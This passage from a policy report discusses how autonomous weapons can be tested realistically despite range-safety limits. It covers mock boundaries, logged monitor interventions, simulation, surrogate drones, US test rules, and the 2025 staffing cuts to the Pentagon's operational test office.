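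| Chasing a target past a boundary | A mock boundary in the middle of the range | The roads, people and traffic beyond a real one |
| Manoeuvring at close range in a large group | Cheap drones that run the same software, without lanes | The speed and turning circle of the real vehicle |

The mast is useful because the test then needs neither a flight nor a shot. The 95% success rate in the earlier example of target choice would be far too low for a weapon used near civilians. Supporting a 99.9% rate takes 2,995 correct choices in a row, and a team could record people walking past a camera that many times. The team would need many different volunteers, because ten people walking past 300 times each would be much weaker evidence than 3,000 people walking past once each.

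The easiest improvement in any test is to log every intervention as a finding. The team records which limit the vehicle was approaching, which command the monitor replaced, and which command the software issued next. Engineers can then load that moment into a simulator and let the same software continue. If the simulation is inconclusive, a cautious analyst counts the run as dangerous.

If the cleared area is large enough, a monitor can record without acting, as NASA's did for 61 flights. A smaller battery reduces the area that must be cleared, as it does for a drone without a termination system. Testers can't run longer missions, but they see everything the software does before the battery runs out.

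LVC testing can put simulated civilians and friendly soldiers in front of a real drone over empty ground. But the drone's camera still shows empty ground unless engineers simulate its picture too, and simulated people do only what a programmer thought of. In its 2025 report, DOT&E says that range safety constrains live testing and calls for investment in "credible synthetic range capability" for autonomous systems. This suggests that existing simulations cannot yet make up for the limits on live testing.

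Surrogate platforms carry the same software on a different vehicle, so a team can risk a cheap one. They are most useful for questions about logic, such as whether two drones agree on who attacks which target, and less useful for questions about timing. The small drone in the earlier examples can brake to a stop in 40 metres, while the jet drone needs a turn radius of 2.3 km, so software that decides too late to save the jet drone could still save the small one.

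In deliberate failure tests, the team causes a fault, for example by cutting the link, feeding the vehicle a false position or disabling a sensor. The guidebook lists this method as "failure path testing". Starting with single faults is sensible, but the Fire Scout and Chancellorsville cases both involved a failure followed by a bad response to it. A range should therefore also deliberately disable the first backup, with a separate safeguard ready.

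Uncrewed targets let testers fire at something realistic. In January 2026, the Navy took delivery of a 260-foot Mobile Ship Target at Port Hueneme. Staff will operate it remotely during weapons tests. Seapower (2026) describes it as reusable, so testers will presumably try not to sink it. For the most damaging tests, a range needs an expendable target, usually an older or simpler one.

When none of these methods can show what the safe test leaves out, the test plan should state the limitation. DOT&E's *Test Limitations OT Examples 3.0* gives model wording for an invented missile called Sea Shark. In the example, the test unit cannot fire again at targets that survive the first shot. The plan calls this a departure from realism, proposes a simulation for now, and schedules another live test for when production missiles become available.

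The remaining option is to restrict how soldiers use the weapon. If a team tested how the weapon chooses targets only when no people were within 500 metres, the military could approve it only for places where that condition holds. Software can easily enforce limits on where and when the weapon operates, but a limit on who is nearby depends on the commander's knowledge of the area, which may be poor in war. Commanders will also face pressure to relax that limit when the weapon seems to work.

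### What American rules require of testers

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic developmental and operational testing of autonomous weapons. The weapons must work against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. They must also complete an attack within the time and area their commander intended, and if they cannot, they must stop or ask the operator for input. Mock boundaries can help testers check this last requirement, since a working geofence would hide a failure to meet it.

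The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives more detailed instructions for operational and live-fire tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Testers must withhold a set of test data from developers. They must document unexpected behaviour, measure how often the system performs unintended tasks, and check whether users can recognise and react to surprises. Their strategy must include simulation for "infrequent and dangerous conditions", and they must combine live and simulated testing to explore failures safely.

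These duties cover much of the problem, but their wording would let a team leave its monitor's interventions out of the report. An intervention would count as unexpected behaviour only if the team chose to treat it that way, so a team that expected its monitor to intervene 60 times could report no unexpected behaviour. Requiring every report to give the number of interventions and the reason for each would fix this with little extra work.

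The manual also leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, such as pictures marked "tank" or "truck". It therefore does not cover software that learned to fly by trial and error in simulation, like the neural-network wingman in the Have Leash study. The excluded methods produce some of the software whose behaviour is hardest to predict.

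Both documents are due to change. In its annual report, published in March 2026, DOT&E promised to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy and manuals, and an update to the directive was ordered that June.

### The cuts to the test office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended its contractor support. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says the office had redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

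The order reduced the number of people who independently check whether a safe test was also realistic enough to be useful. It did not change range safety rules, and range commanders still decide whether a test may go ahead.

In August 2026 members of the congressional armed services committees wrote to Hegseth to oppose the cuts to the office. Their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) quotes GAO figures showing that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, while the number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173. The number of programmes per authorised civilian post therefore rose from about two to nearly six. A defence official had told DefenseScoop that the office employed only 82 civilians before the order, so some of the 126 posts were probably vacant.

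DOT&E says it merged some entries and removed others that no longer met its criteria, so the shorter list does not mean that 92 programmes lost all scrutiny. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that although the changes streamlined some processes, the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to the letter, staff also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months when the contractor support ended.

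New autonomous weapons could well go through the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and early production, because the Pentagon wants them quickly. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, and GAO reported concerns that the services might use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO made no formal recommendations but asked whether Congress should put these programmes explicitly under DOT&E's authority.

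It is too early to measure the effect on test quality, because fiscal 2025 ended only four months after the order. That year the office judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, much as in the previous nine years. A later improvement would also be hard to interpret, because a smaller office could look less closely and find fewer problems.

Outsiders may not see the later figures at all. By 31 July 2026 the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї*, from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, attributes the removal to fear that adversaries could use AI to exploit the data. The fear is plausible because AI makes it easier to combine weaknesses scattered across decades of reports. The lawmakers object that the reports were unclassified and that Congress always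 intended the public to have them.

The watchdog group POGO has archived the old reports. They contain much of the public evidence on ship self-defence, including the minimum distances and the Aegis software errors. If range safety leaves a similar gap in the testing of an autonomous weapon, there may be no public report that describes it.
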